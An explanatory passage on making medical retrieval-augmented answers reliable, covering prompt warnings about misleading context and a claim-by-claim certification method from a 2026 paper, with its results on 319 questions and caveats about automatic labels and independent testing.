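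Adding a warning to the prompt takes less work but is much less effective. Telling three models that the added medical context might be false or outdated lowered the share of overturned answers by 10 to 14 percentage points, but many right answers still became wrong.

A system can also withhold only the claims that its documents don't support, instead of refusing to answer at all. The system in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Kan, 2026) splits an answer into claims and compares each with the retrieved text. It then states each claim directly, states it with conditions, reports a conflict or leaves it out. For the mammography question, it might give the starting age without conditions and report that two documents disagree about the interval.

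On 319 test questions from public medical sources, such as drug labels and research abstracts, 8.8% of the critical claims were unsupported when the system stated every claim. The full selection method removed all the unsupported critical claims and kept 99.7% of the usable claims. A simple score threshold also removed all the unsupported claims and kept 97.3% of the usable ones.

The result of zero is less convincing because Kan derived the labels automatically from the way he built the test. When reviewers rechecked 100 of them against official sources, they agreed with 73. The system chose the right type of response, such as a full answer or a partial one, 90.0% of the time, but a rule based only on the type of source and question, without using the evidence, was right 93.1% of the time. Kan works for a technology company and is the paper's only author, so the method needs an independent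 test with expert labels before a hospital relies on it.
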